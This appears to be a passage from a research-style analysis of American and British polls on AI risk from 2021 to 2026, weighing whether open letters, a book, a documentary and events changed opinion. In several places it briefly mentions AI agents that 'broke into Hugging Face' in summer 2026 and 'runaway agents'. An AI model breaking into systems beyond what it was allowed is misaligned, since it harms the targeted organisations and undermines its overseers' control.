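The Center for Humane Technology could survey some viewers of its film *The AI Doc*, because they can download a discussion guide and join a campaign on the film's web page. Cinemas or community groups could show a code for an anonymous poll before and after a screening, as the Harvard organisers did. Because the film includes optimists, the polls would also show whether people's estimates still rise when the material is less one-sided.

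The book's effect on its readers would be harder to measure. People who buy a book with that title have probably thought about the danger already, and those who finish it are likely to be the ones who found it convincing. A survey of finishers therefore couldn't separate the book's effect from the effect of who chose to buy and finish it. Researchers could instead offer free copies to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone some weeks later, including people who didn't finish the book.

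## Repeated polls since 2021

Americans are warier of AI than they were in 2021. The largest jump came between December 2022 and August 2023, and the polls show different trends since then. The share who feel more concerned than excited about AI has stayed at about half. Concern that AI will end the human race fell by ten points and then recovered, and the belief that AI does more harm than good also fell and recovered. The share who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction has risen in every survey.

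Among these trackers, Pew Research Center (2026) has the only American series with a reading from before ChatGPT. YouGov has asked about extinction since April 2023. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* has the latest figure for awareness. The last row of the table is a British series.

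| Tracker | Answer counted | Results | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "More concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (1–7 November 2021), 38% (12–18 December 2022), 52% (31 July–6 August 2023), 51% (12–18 August 2024), 50% (9–15 June 2025), 52% (22–28 June 2026) | US adults; 3,488 in the latest survey |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% (early April 2023), 46% (7–11 April 2023), 43% (20 November 2023), 36% (27 November–3 December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (27–30 June 2025), 45% (31 March–2 April 2026) | US adults or adult citizens; 20,810 in the first poll, about 1,000 to 2,000 in the others |
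| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | US adults |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Names AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (later in 2026) | 300 US adults per survey, from Prolific |
| YouGov, Britain | Picks "robots/artificial intelligence" from a list as one of up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022), 17% (2023) | Adults in Great Britain; 1,747 in 2022 |

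### The rise of 2023

Pew's December 2022 survey began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, one point higher than a year earlier. By the first week of August 2023, the share had risen to 52%. Pew asked the same question in December 2022 and August 2023, so the longer wording it used in 2021 can't explain that rise.

The release of ChatGPT therefore did not change opinion immediately, although many people had probably not heard of it by mid-December. Over the next seven months, many people tried chatbots, journalists covered them heavily, and campaigners published the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Pew's two polls can't show how much each of these contributed.

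Much of the rise came from people with mixed feelings. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

Pew's readings since then have all been between 50% and 52%. The latest came nine months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published and three months after *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas. If either changed how Americans as a whole feel about AI in daily life, the effect was too small or too brief to appear in these polls. Pew finished the latest survey before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so it has no reading yet from after the events of summer 2026. Pew also added some telephone interviews after June 2024, but the figure hardly changed between the last online-only survey and the first that included them.

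Britain had a similar jump. YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, and the share who picked AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose, but it still trailed nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The two polls were fifteen months apart, so it is even harder to tell which event mattered than it is with Pew's figures.

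Britons named AI more often as a way humanity might end, but they did not come to see extinction as more likely. In both years, about one in ten expected an extinction event in their lifetime. The interviews with students in Budapest were consistent with this.

The British rise also seems to have levelled off quickly. In spring 2023, 17% of Britons told YouGov that their first thought about AI was about its apocalyptic potential. The figure was 18% that November, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, even though the UK was hosting an AI safety summit that week and the newspapers were full of warnings. Both times, about half thought first of jobs and everyday life.

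In a British YouGov poll of December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The questions are too different to treat this as a rise from 17%. For the 17% question, respondents chose three items from a list that also included nuclear war, while the December 2025 question, like Quinnipiac's, was only about what "could" happen. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings in September 2026, suggests that British worry has kept growing.

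### Concern about extinction fell, then recovered

YouGov's American question is the closest thing to a long-running measure of concern about existential risk, although it covers only extinction, not permanent disempowerment. YouGov first asked it in two polls in April 2023, just after the pause letter. Before the extinction question in the larger poll, YouGov asked people about a pause in AI development and quoted the letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press said this could have frightened people into saying they were concerned.

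YouGov ran the question again a few days later with that problem removed. It moved the pause question after the extinction question, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI, and put the question about concern only to people who had not called extinction from AI impossible. The result was 46% again. The order of the questions evidently didn't matter much, which makes it safer to compare YouGov polls that asked different questions around this one. But in April 2026 the question came after 29 others, most of them about AI and several about its harms, and YouGov has not tested how that affects answers.

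The second April poll also shows why the level of concern means less than the trend. When YouGov asked about extinction in general, 43% were concerned, but when it asked about extinction caused by AI, 46% were. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about the second should also be worried about the first. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a particular cause makes people more likely to express concern. If this inflates the answers by about the same amount each time, changes over the years are still informative. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

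Concern was slightly lower by November 2023, when YouGov (2023) recorded 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was down to 36% a year later. The fall of ten points from April 2023 is too large to be chance. YouGov did not ask people why they were less worried, but fading attention is a plausible explanation, since the letters and the heavy news coverage of chatbots were by then more than a year old.

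According to YouGov (2025), concern recovered from 37% in March 2025 to 43% at the end of June. None of the major exposures fits this timing, because the book came out that September and the last big open letter was two years old. Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the share who were *very* concerned rose by five points for each of four other harms: deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and loss of face-to-face contact.

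Concern about extinction rose along with all of these, which makes its rise harder to attribute to arguments about superhuman AI. People who are tired of AI-generated junk and distrust the companies behind it may answer any question about AI more pessimistically, including one about extinction.

The figures barely changed in the nine months after June 2025. YouGov's poll ending on 2 April 2026 found 46% expecting negative effects on society, 63% very concerned about deepfakes (the same as the previous June) and 45% concerned about extinction. The two-point rise in concern about extinction is well within the margin of error. The book came out during those months. *The AI Doc* had been in cinemas for only four days when interviewing began, so it could have had little effect on the result.

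Unlike the general mood, American workers' concern about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI has barely changed. In YouGov polls, 35% were concerned in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expect AI to cause job losses in the country as a whole rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 according to Pew. People seem to find it easier to believe that AI threatens workers in general than that it threatens them.

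The headline figure for extinction also conceals a change among people who weren't concerned. In November 2023, 47% of Americans were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI would end the human race, and 11% were not sure. In April 2026, 38% were unconcerned and 18% were not sure. The concerned share had risen by only two points. If people who were not sure are left out, it went from 48% to 54%:

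$$\frac{43}{43+47} \approx 0.48, \qquad \frac{45}{45+38} \approx 0.54$$

This could mean that fewer people now dismiss the idea outright. It could also be an effect of the format, because the 2023 figures come from a one-day poll of US adults and the 2026 figures from a long survey of adult citizens. People tired of answering questions about AI may click "not sure" more often.

### Harm, good and what comes to mind

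Gallup's polls show a pattern much like YouGov's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Few of the people who stopped holding that view came to think AI did more good than harm. In 2026, 52% said it does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% said it does more good. Gallup describes the 2026 result as the end of two years of improving attitudes.

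Those two years of improvement depend on the series starting in 2023, when Gallup first asked the question. By then the rise in Pew's figures had begun or was already over, and Gallup's first reading of 40% may have been unusually high. If so, the fall to 31% was partly a return to normal, and the rise to 39% in 2026 is more remarkable than it looks in a series that ends about where it began. Gallup has no reading from 2021 or 2022 to check this against.

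The Observatory's awareness figures have never fallen, but they come from the smallest samples and the roughest method. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other.

The first figure, 7% in December 2022, may include Dutch people, although the participants are described as US residents. That month the Observatory also tested ten articles and videos on American and Dutch adults, about 7% of whom named AI before reading anything, and the figure in the series may come from that test. The more exact figure, 6.9%, suggests that it includes only Americans. No whole number of people out of 500 comes to 6.9%, but 24 out of 350 does, and 350 would remain without the three groups of 50 who read Dutch articles. This is only a clue, because a few dropouts could produce the same figure by chance.

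The Observatory has also described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as an increase of 178%. The correct figure is 78%:

$$\frac{12.3 - 6.9}{6.9} \approx 0.78$$

The mistake, which makes a small rise look dramatic, probably came about because the later figure is 178% *of* the earlier one. Awareness rose by about 5 percentage points in the four months to April 2023, by 3 in the following year, by 9 in the twenty months to December 2025 and by 10 in less than a year after that. The Observatory suggests that awareness may now be growing about as fast as it did after ChatGPT came out. The figures are consistent with that, but with 300 people in each survey the rates are very uncertain, and the early rate depends on the doubtful first reading. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, but offers this as a personal impression.

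Another reason for caution is that the bias in a Prolific sample may change over time. Since 2022, researchers have used the site to show thousands of Americans warnings about AI. Someone who has read there about AI killing everyone is more likely to think of AI when asked about extinction. This probably affects too few people to explain the rise from 7% to 34%, but it could explain a few percentage points of it.

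### Why the results differ in shape

The polls disagree partly because they were taken at different times. The Observatory did no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so it would have missed a dip in awareness similar to the dip in concern that YouGov found in late 2024. Pew asks about once a year and could have missed a brief dip, though its August 2024 and June 2025 surveys show little sign of a fall.

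The rest probably comes from the questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times, so Pew's figure can stay at 52% while concern deepens. It would fall only if people became more excited or less concerned, and since 2023 only about one American in ten has been more excited than concerned. A measure of this kind can rise sharply when many people first become more concerned than excited, then change little afterward.

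YouGov asks how worried people are about one extreme outcome, on which most people have no settled opinion. Their answers probably depend on how much they have heard about AI lately and how they feel about it in general, which would account for the fall and recovery. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, and that judgement could soften as they use chatbots without coming to harm, even if they remain uneasy about where the technology is heading. This would explain why Gallup's figure fell between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's stayed flat, but it is a guess, since neither pollster asked people the reasons for their answers.

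The Observatory's question depends mostly on memory, because people have to think of AI themselves, and they are unlikely to forget the idea once they have heard it many times. Awareness also started far below concern, so it had more room to grow. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI, but only 12% named AI in answer to the Observatory's question. Three years later the figures were 45% and 34%. The samples are different, so the gap between the figures is only approximate, but its narrowing suggests that much of the growth in awareness could have come from people who would already have said they were concerned if asked. If so, the events since 2023 did more to bring AI to mind than to make people afraid of it.

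### Young adults

Pew's flat national figure hides two large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
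| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. From 2023 to 2026 it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The share who were mainly concerned was 17 points higher in the older group than in the younger one in 2023, and 8 points lower in 2026. McClain and Park concentrate on the young, but the fall among the older group matters just as much in explaining why the national figure did not change.

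Gallup found nearly the same pattern among adults under 30. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Like Pew's figure, it fell by three points in 2024 and then rose sharply twice. Gallup and Pew used different questions and samples, so the similarity is unlikely to be an accident. The rise among young adults since 2024 is one of the best-supported findings in these series.

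The cause of this change is harder to identify. Expectations about work are a good candidate. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Gallup's, the share who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. Over that year, the share of young adults who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Most young adults use chatbots, so they can judge them from experience, and Pew found that they are as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. These views have little to do with books or films about extinction, although young people may also have read or seen some.

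Neither Pew nor Gallup followed the same people over time. Someone who was 29 in 2021 is in the next age group in 2026, and people born in five of the twelve birth years that make up the youngest group in 2026 were children in 2021. Some of the change therefore comes from new adults with gloomier views rather than from people changing their minds.

Young adults were already the age group most worried about extinction in 2023. In YouGov's second poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey four months later, older people were much more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned about AI. Both results can be right, because only Pew asked people to weigh their excitement about AI against their concern. A young adult could be excited about AI in daily life and also think that it might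 kill everyone.

Young Americans in 2023 were more pessimistic than older people about humanity's survival in general, not only about AI. The age gap in worry was about as large for extinction from any cause (62% of adults under 30 against 29% of older people) as for extinction from AI. Three in ten adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. Concern about extinction from AI was also higher among frequent users of AI tools (63%) than among people who never used them (37%). Some of that difference is probably due to age, because younger people use AI more.

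### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls suggest that the gap began to open before the summer of 2026. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In the April poll, 51% of Democrats expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 41% of Republicans.

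But the gap probably widened a good deal during the summer. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them would add almost five points to the national figure:

$$0.25 \times 19 \approx 4.8$$

The national figure in April 2026 was 45%, no higher than in spring 2023. Either people who are neither liberal nor conservative had become less concerned by then, or much of the rise among liberals came after April. The second seems more likely because so much happened between April and September, but this is an inference from the national figure.

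From 2021, Pew's polls found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) shows that the gap had vanished by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned. The national figure barely changed while the gap closed, so concern probably fell among Republicans as it rose among Democrats. YouGov's polls also show people on the left becoming more worried relative to people on the right, but there the shift opened a gap between liberals and conservatives.

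In a poll taken from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question was new, so the poll can't show when Democrats and Republicans diverged. It does suggest that they now hold quite different views before they hear a warning about AI, which was not the case when campaigners published the letters of 2023.

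Some of the rise in concern among liberals may reflect a rise among young people. Young Americans are more liberal than older ones, so greater concern among the young would raise the figure for liberals even if politics had no effect. Age could not explain the full 19-point rise, because under-30s are a minority of liberals and their concern would have had to rise by an implausible amount. Changes in how people describe themselves could also matter. If some worried moderates began to call themselves liberals between 2023 and 2026, concern among liberals would have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

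## Polls taken around open letters, incidents and warnings

Polls taken before and after the main events since 2023 show little sign that any single event made people more worried about extinction from AI. Concern was slightly lower six months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement than before, and Americans' general opinion of AI was almost the same before and after the release of *The AI Doc*. Worry was high in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and warnings, but most pollsters measured it with questions that have no earlier results to compare with.

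### Tying a change to one event

To link a change in national opinion to an event, researchers need two polls with an identically worded question, one shortly before the event and one shortly after. A shorter gap leaves less time for other news to affect the answers. They also need an earlier poll to show whether opinion was already changing.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and was 53% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll). The whole rise came before the events of summer 2026. Without the March poll, the nine-point difference between April 2025 and September 2026 could have been credited to those events.

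A trend is still a poor guide to what would have happened without the event. The share rose by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 61% by September. Compared with that forecast, the break-in and the warnings made Americans eight points less gloomy, which is hard to believe. More likely, the rise had ended on its own.

Polls are also too small to pick up most events. An event reaches only part of the public and changes the minds of only some of the people it reaches. If 30% of adults hear about an open letter and one in ten of them becomes concerned as a result, the national figure rises by

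$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03,$$

or 3 points. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the rise would look like noise. The pollster would need about 2,200 people each time for it to reach two standard errors.

When news breaks during a survey, researchers can compare the people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. Political scientists call this the unexpected-event design. Both groups are recruited the same way and asked the same questions, only days apart. If the date people answered is unrelated to their opinions, the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment.

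That condition often fails, because people who answer an online survey in its first hours tend to differ from those who answer only after several reminders. Researchers can check whether the two groups match on age, education and party, and adjust for any differences. They can also make the same comparison around a date with no such event, to see whether early and late respondents differ anyway.

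The design also requires news that spreads fast. It would have worked badly for the release of ChatGPT, which few people heard about in the first days, and is much better suited to something like a president's remark.

### Agreement with the letters of 2023

In July 2023, about two months after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction risk, 70% of American voters agreed with it. This figure can't show whether the statement changed opinion, because there is no earlier poll on the sentence to compare it with, and people could agree without having heard of the statement or its signatories. The sentence is also easy to agree with, since it asks people to endorse a priority without mentioning any trade-offs and lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone takes seriously.

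People also agree readily with other mild statements about the danger. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, reported in August that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in a YouGov poll believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In April, only 46% of adults had told YouGov they were concerned that AI *would* end it. The gap probably arose because YouGov asked in the later poll what AI *could* do, as Quinnipiac did, since it is very unlikely that 30% of the country changed its mind in four months.

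In April 2023 YouGov ran something close to an experiment on the pause letter. It divided a sample into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group asked only the question, 61% in the group that first read the case for a pause, and 60% in the group that read the cases for and against. The letter's reasons therefore added about three points at most. Some people in the first group had presumably already heard of the letter, which would shrink the difference, but the result suggests that most supporters of a pause would have supported one without the letter.

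YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, using identical wording before and after the Center's statement. It polled 20,810 adults on 3 April (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 on 20 November (YouGov, 2023).

| Answer | 3 April 2023 | 20 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 23% | 24% |
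| Not at all concerned | 17% | 23% |
| Not sure | 13% | 11% |

The three-point fall in concern is about 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula, but only about 2 with a design effect as large as Annenberg's, so it may not be real. The six-point rise in people who were "not at all" concerned is much harder to attribute to chance. It happened while the public was hearing more than ever about AI causing extinction. Some people may have listened to the argument and rejected it, or sided with the scientists who argued against it. Others may have tried a chatbot and not found it frightening.

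The two polls were taken nearly eight months apart, so they could have missed a brief rise in worry in June. No before-and-after comparison is possible for the pause letter, because YouGov first asked the question after the letter came out.

Other polls from that spring can't show whether the statement changed opinion, because their wording differs. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, about six weeks before the statement, and designed its questions to test YouGov's findings in different words. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. In YouGov's second April poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. If YouGov had asked its question in June instead and got the same result, the statement would have appeared to double the share of people who thought extinction was likely.

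### A documentary between two surveys

The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its first 2026 survey on 20 March, a week before *The AI Doc* opened, and ran its second from 16 June to 19 July. It used the same wording both times. The last column of the table covers only the 1,241 people who answered both surveys.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in the same people (95% interval) |
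|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Americans' overall view of AI did not get worse after the film came out. The share who wanted more regulation rose, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The share who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% before the film and 76% after.

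The film may still have changed its viewers' attitudes. Suppose 5% of adults had seen it by July and it turned one viewer in five against AI. The national figure would have risen by one point, well inside the interval. Annenberg could have tested the film's effect far better by asking people in the second survey whether they had seen it, then comparing how viewers' and non-viewers' answers had changed since March. Viewers would still have chosen to see the film, but their March answers would show how they already differed from non-viewers.

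Annenberg's questionnaire also left out the film's subject, extinction, although it asked about AI's effect on jobs, privacy, children and ten other things. A viewer who left the film newly afraid of extinction might have told Annenberg that AI's impact would be negative, or might have thought of the next ten years and given the same answer as before.

The film can't explain the change in attitudes to data centres. A 12-point rise in opposition would require at least 12% of all adults to have seen it and changed their minds about a local building project. Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans, 12 among Democrats and 16 among people aged 65 and over, which looks more like a reaction to something that affected all these groups. In the first survey, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, so electricity bills are a plausible cause.

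Individual answers changed more than the averages did. The correlation between a person's two answers on AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Some of this change reflects careless answers or second thoughts about a vague question, but many people must have moved in opposite directions while the average stayed the same.

By accident, the second Annenberg survey also has the right shape for an unexpected-event comparison. Annenberg collected it in two parts, with 652 people answering between 16 and 28 June and 668 between 7 and 19 July, the month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Annenberg gives a margin of error for each part but no separate answers. From those margins, the two parts would have to differ by about 7 points before the gap became significant:

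$$\sqrt{4.97^2 + 4.88^2} \approx 7.0$$

An effect that large is unlikely. Most of the people in Engagious' focus groups had still not heard of the break-in in August.

### The summer and September of 2026

The warnings of September came too close together for any poll to separate their effects. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) lists the events of about a week. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. The break-in and the letter from AI company employees had come less than two months earlier. Pollsters began their surveys within days, so they measured the public's response to all of these events at once.

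The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% saw a very small one or none. The 17% is hard to interpret, because people may have meant that the danger certainly exists, not that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

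A majority of Americans may well have given a similar answer before the summer, although Landymore's headline describes them as "now" terrified. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported on an autumn 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll in which most Americans already thought AI would one day destroy humanity. The two polls used different wording, so they can't show whether belief rose or fell in between, but they make it doubtful that the September warnings created the majority.

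The same doubt applies to Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac's March trend tables have no question about survival to compare it with. But when a question asks what AI *could* do, about three-quarters of people tend to choose the worried answer. That was true of American voters of both parties in summer 2023 and of Britons in December 2025, when 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The three questions differ, and one was asked in a different country, but 73% looks like the usual result for a question of this kind. One would expect a higher figure if the events of the summer had frightened many new people.

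Quinnipiac did ask its question about harm in day-to-day life in March as well, and the result barely changed, from 55% to 53%. The film's general release, the September warnings and everything in between fell between those two polls. The question is a weak test of fear of extinction, though, because someone can expect AI to help with everyday tasks like shopping and homework and still expect it to do something terrible later.

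After a summer of news about runaway agents, Quinnipiac respondents were still more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). In a poll reported on 18 September in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The results are compatible because Quinnipiac made people choose one danger, while CBS respondents could worry about several.

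Here are the comparisons from 2023 to 2026, with the events that fell between the readings:

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | What happened in between | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US: concerned AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) | Center for AI Safety statement | Yes |
| YouGov, Britain: first thought about AI is the risk to human survival | 17% (spring 2023) | 18% (November 2023) | The statement; start of the AI Safety Summit | Yes |
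| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | *The AI Doc* | Yes |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | The film, the break-in, the employees' letter, the September warnings | Yes |
| Quinnipiac: concerned about human survival | None | 73% (September 2026) | | No comparison |
| Politico: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | None | 63% (September 2026) | | No comparison |

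Answers hardly changed on most questions that pollsters had asked before. The exception is the rise among American liberals on YouGov's extinction question, but that comparison spans more than three years, so the rise can't be attributed to any single event. The alarming headlines came from questions with no earlier results to compare against.

Britain has the same problem, although YouGov reported growing worry there in mid-September. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). That question differs from the 2023 one about first thoughts and the 2025 one about threats to humanity. The September poll could serve as a baseline if YouGov repeats the question, but it came too late to measure opinion before the break-in.

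### Trump's "hoax" remark and the gap between the parties

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. American voters often take their cue from politicians they support, so the remark could have made Republicans less worried, or made Democrats more worried out of dislike for him. The limited evidence suggests that the gap between the parties existed before the remark.

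In summer 2023, Republicans were if anything slightly more likely than Democrats to think AI could threaten the human race. By March 2026, when YouGov asked about a technology ending the human race, Democrats were nine points ahead. The wide gap between liberals and conservatives on AI ending humanity probably also predates Trump's remark on 14 September, in which case the remark can't have caused it. YouGov had published the figures showing this gap by the next day, so it had probably finished its interviews before he spoke.

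It is harder to tell whether the remark widened the gap further. In Politico's poll, which was under way when Trump spoke, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. A few days later, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 10-point and 24-point gaps aren't comparable, because Politico's figures include everyone who answered "moderate" or higher, while YouGov's include only the top answer to a question about AI's risks in general. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose the top answer in Politico's poll, "almost certain".

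Public First could look for an effect by comparing the Trump voters it interviewed on 13 September with those it interviewed on the 15th, but the sample is probably too small. If the interviews were spread evenly over the three days and a third of the sample had voted for Trump, there would be about 230 Trump voters a day, and their answers would have to shift by roughly 9 points for the change to be distinguishable from sampling error.

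A poll from just after the remark suggests that Republicans were not following Trump closely on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation, not far from the Democrats' 80% and 10%. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. More than a quarter of Republicans thought Trump put safety first.

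Those answers are only partly reassuring, because almost nobody objects to "safety" and the question did not mention extinction. A Republican could want safe chatbots for children and still agree that talk of the end of the world is a hoax. Trump had also been dismissing such warnings before that week, so any influence could have built up slowly, and comparing answers before and after a single date would not detect it.

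### October and November

None of the autumn polls repeats a September question about extinction, so it is not yet clear whether worry held or faded. Americans were still uneasy. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A day earlier, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted new regulations. In Britain, concern in late October centred on privacy and trust, and half of people still used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

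Comparing these with the September polls to find a trend would be a mistake. In November, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five had more negative answers than positive ones, but the shares depended on the answer options. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were mainly excited. A pollster who dropped the middle answer in October could produce a jump in worry or enthusiasm without anyone changing their mind.

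YouGov's question about AI ending the human race would be the best one to repeat, because YouGov asked it in April 2026, just before the summer's incidents.

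## How long the effects last

A persuasive text has usually lost about half of its effect after ten days, and may have little left after several months. These estimates come from experiments on subjects such as taxes, trade and the death penalty. No one appears to have given people a warning about existential risk from AI and then surveyed them again weeks later. The closest evidence is the second questionnaire, about care robots, in the *Robot and Frank* experiment.

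### Panels on attitudes to AI

Researchers may call a study "longitudinal" or "two-wave" even if they questioned different people each time. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed opinion on AI since 2021, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes the survey as longitudinal. But the researchers excluded earlier participants from later rounds, so the survey is another tracker. It found that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, but it can't show whether a person who became worried stayed worried.

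Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in making decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The change was still there eight months after the release, but Swiss news coverage of AI had roughly tripled, so people were still getting new reasons to think about it.

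In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same Dutch panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. Participants who had heard of ChatGPT rated whether it would make society worse or better on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, then rose to 3.54 in July and August and 3.59 in September and October.

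The spring dip is small, but it is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It came around the time of the pause letter and had disappeared by summer, which fits a scare that faded. The cause is uncertain, though, because the share of the panel who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 73% between the first two of these surveys, and those new to it may have been more pessimistic than the rest. Most of them presumably stayed in the panel while the average recovered, so they are probably not the whole explanation. Dubèl and colleagues emphasise the longer trend, which was slightly upward.

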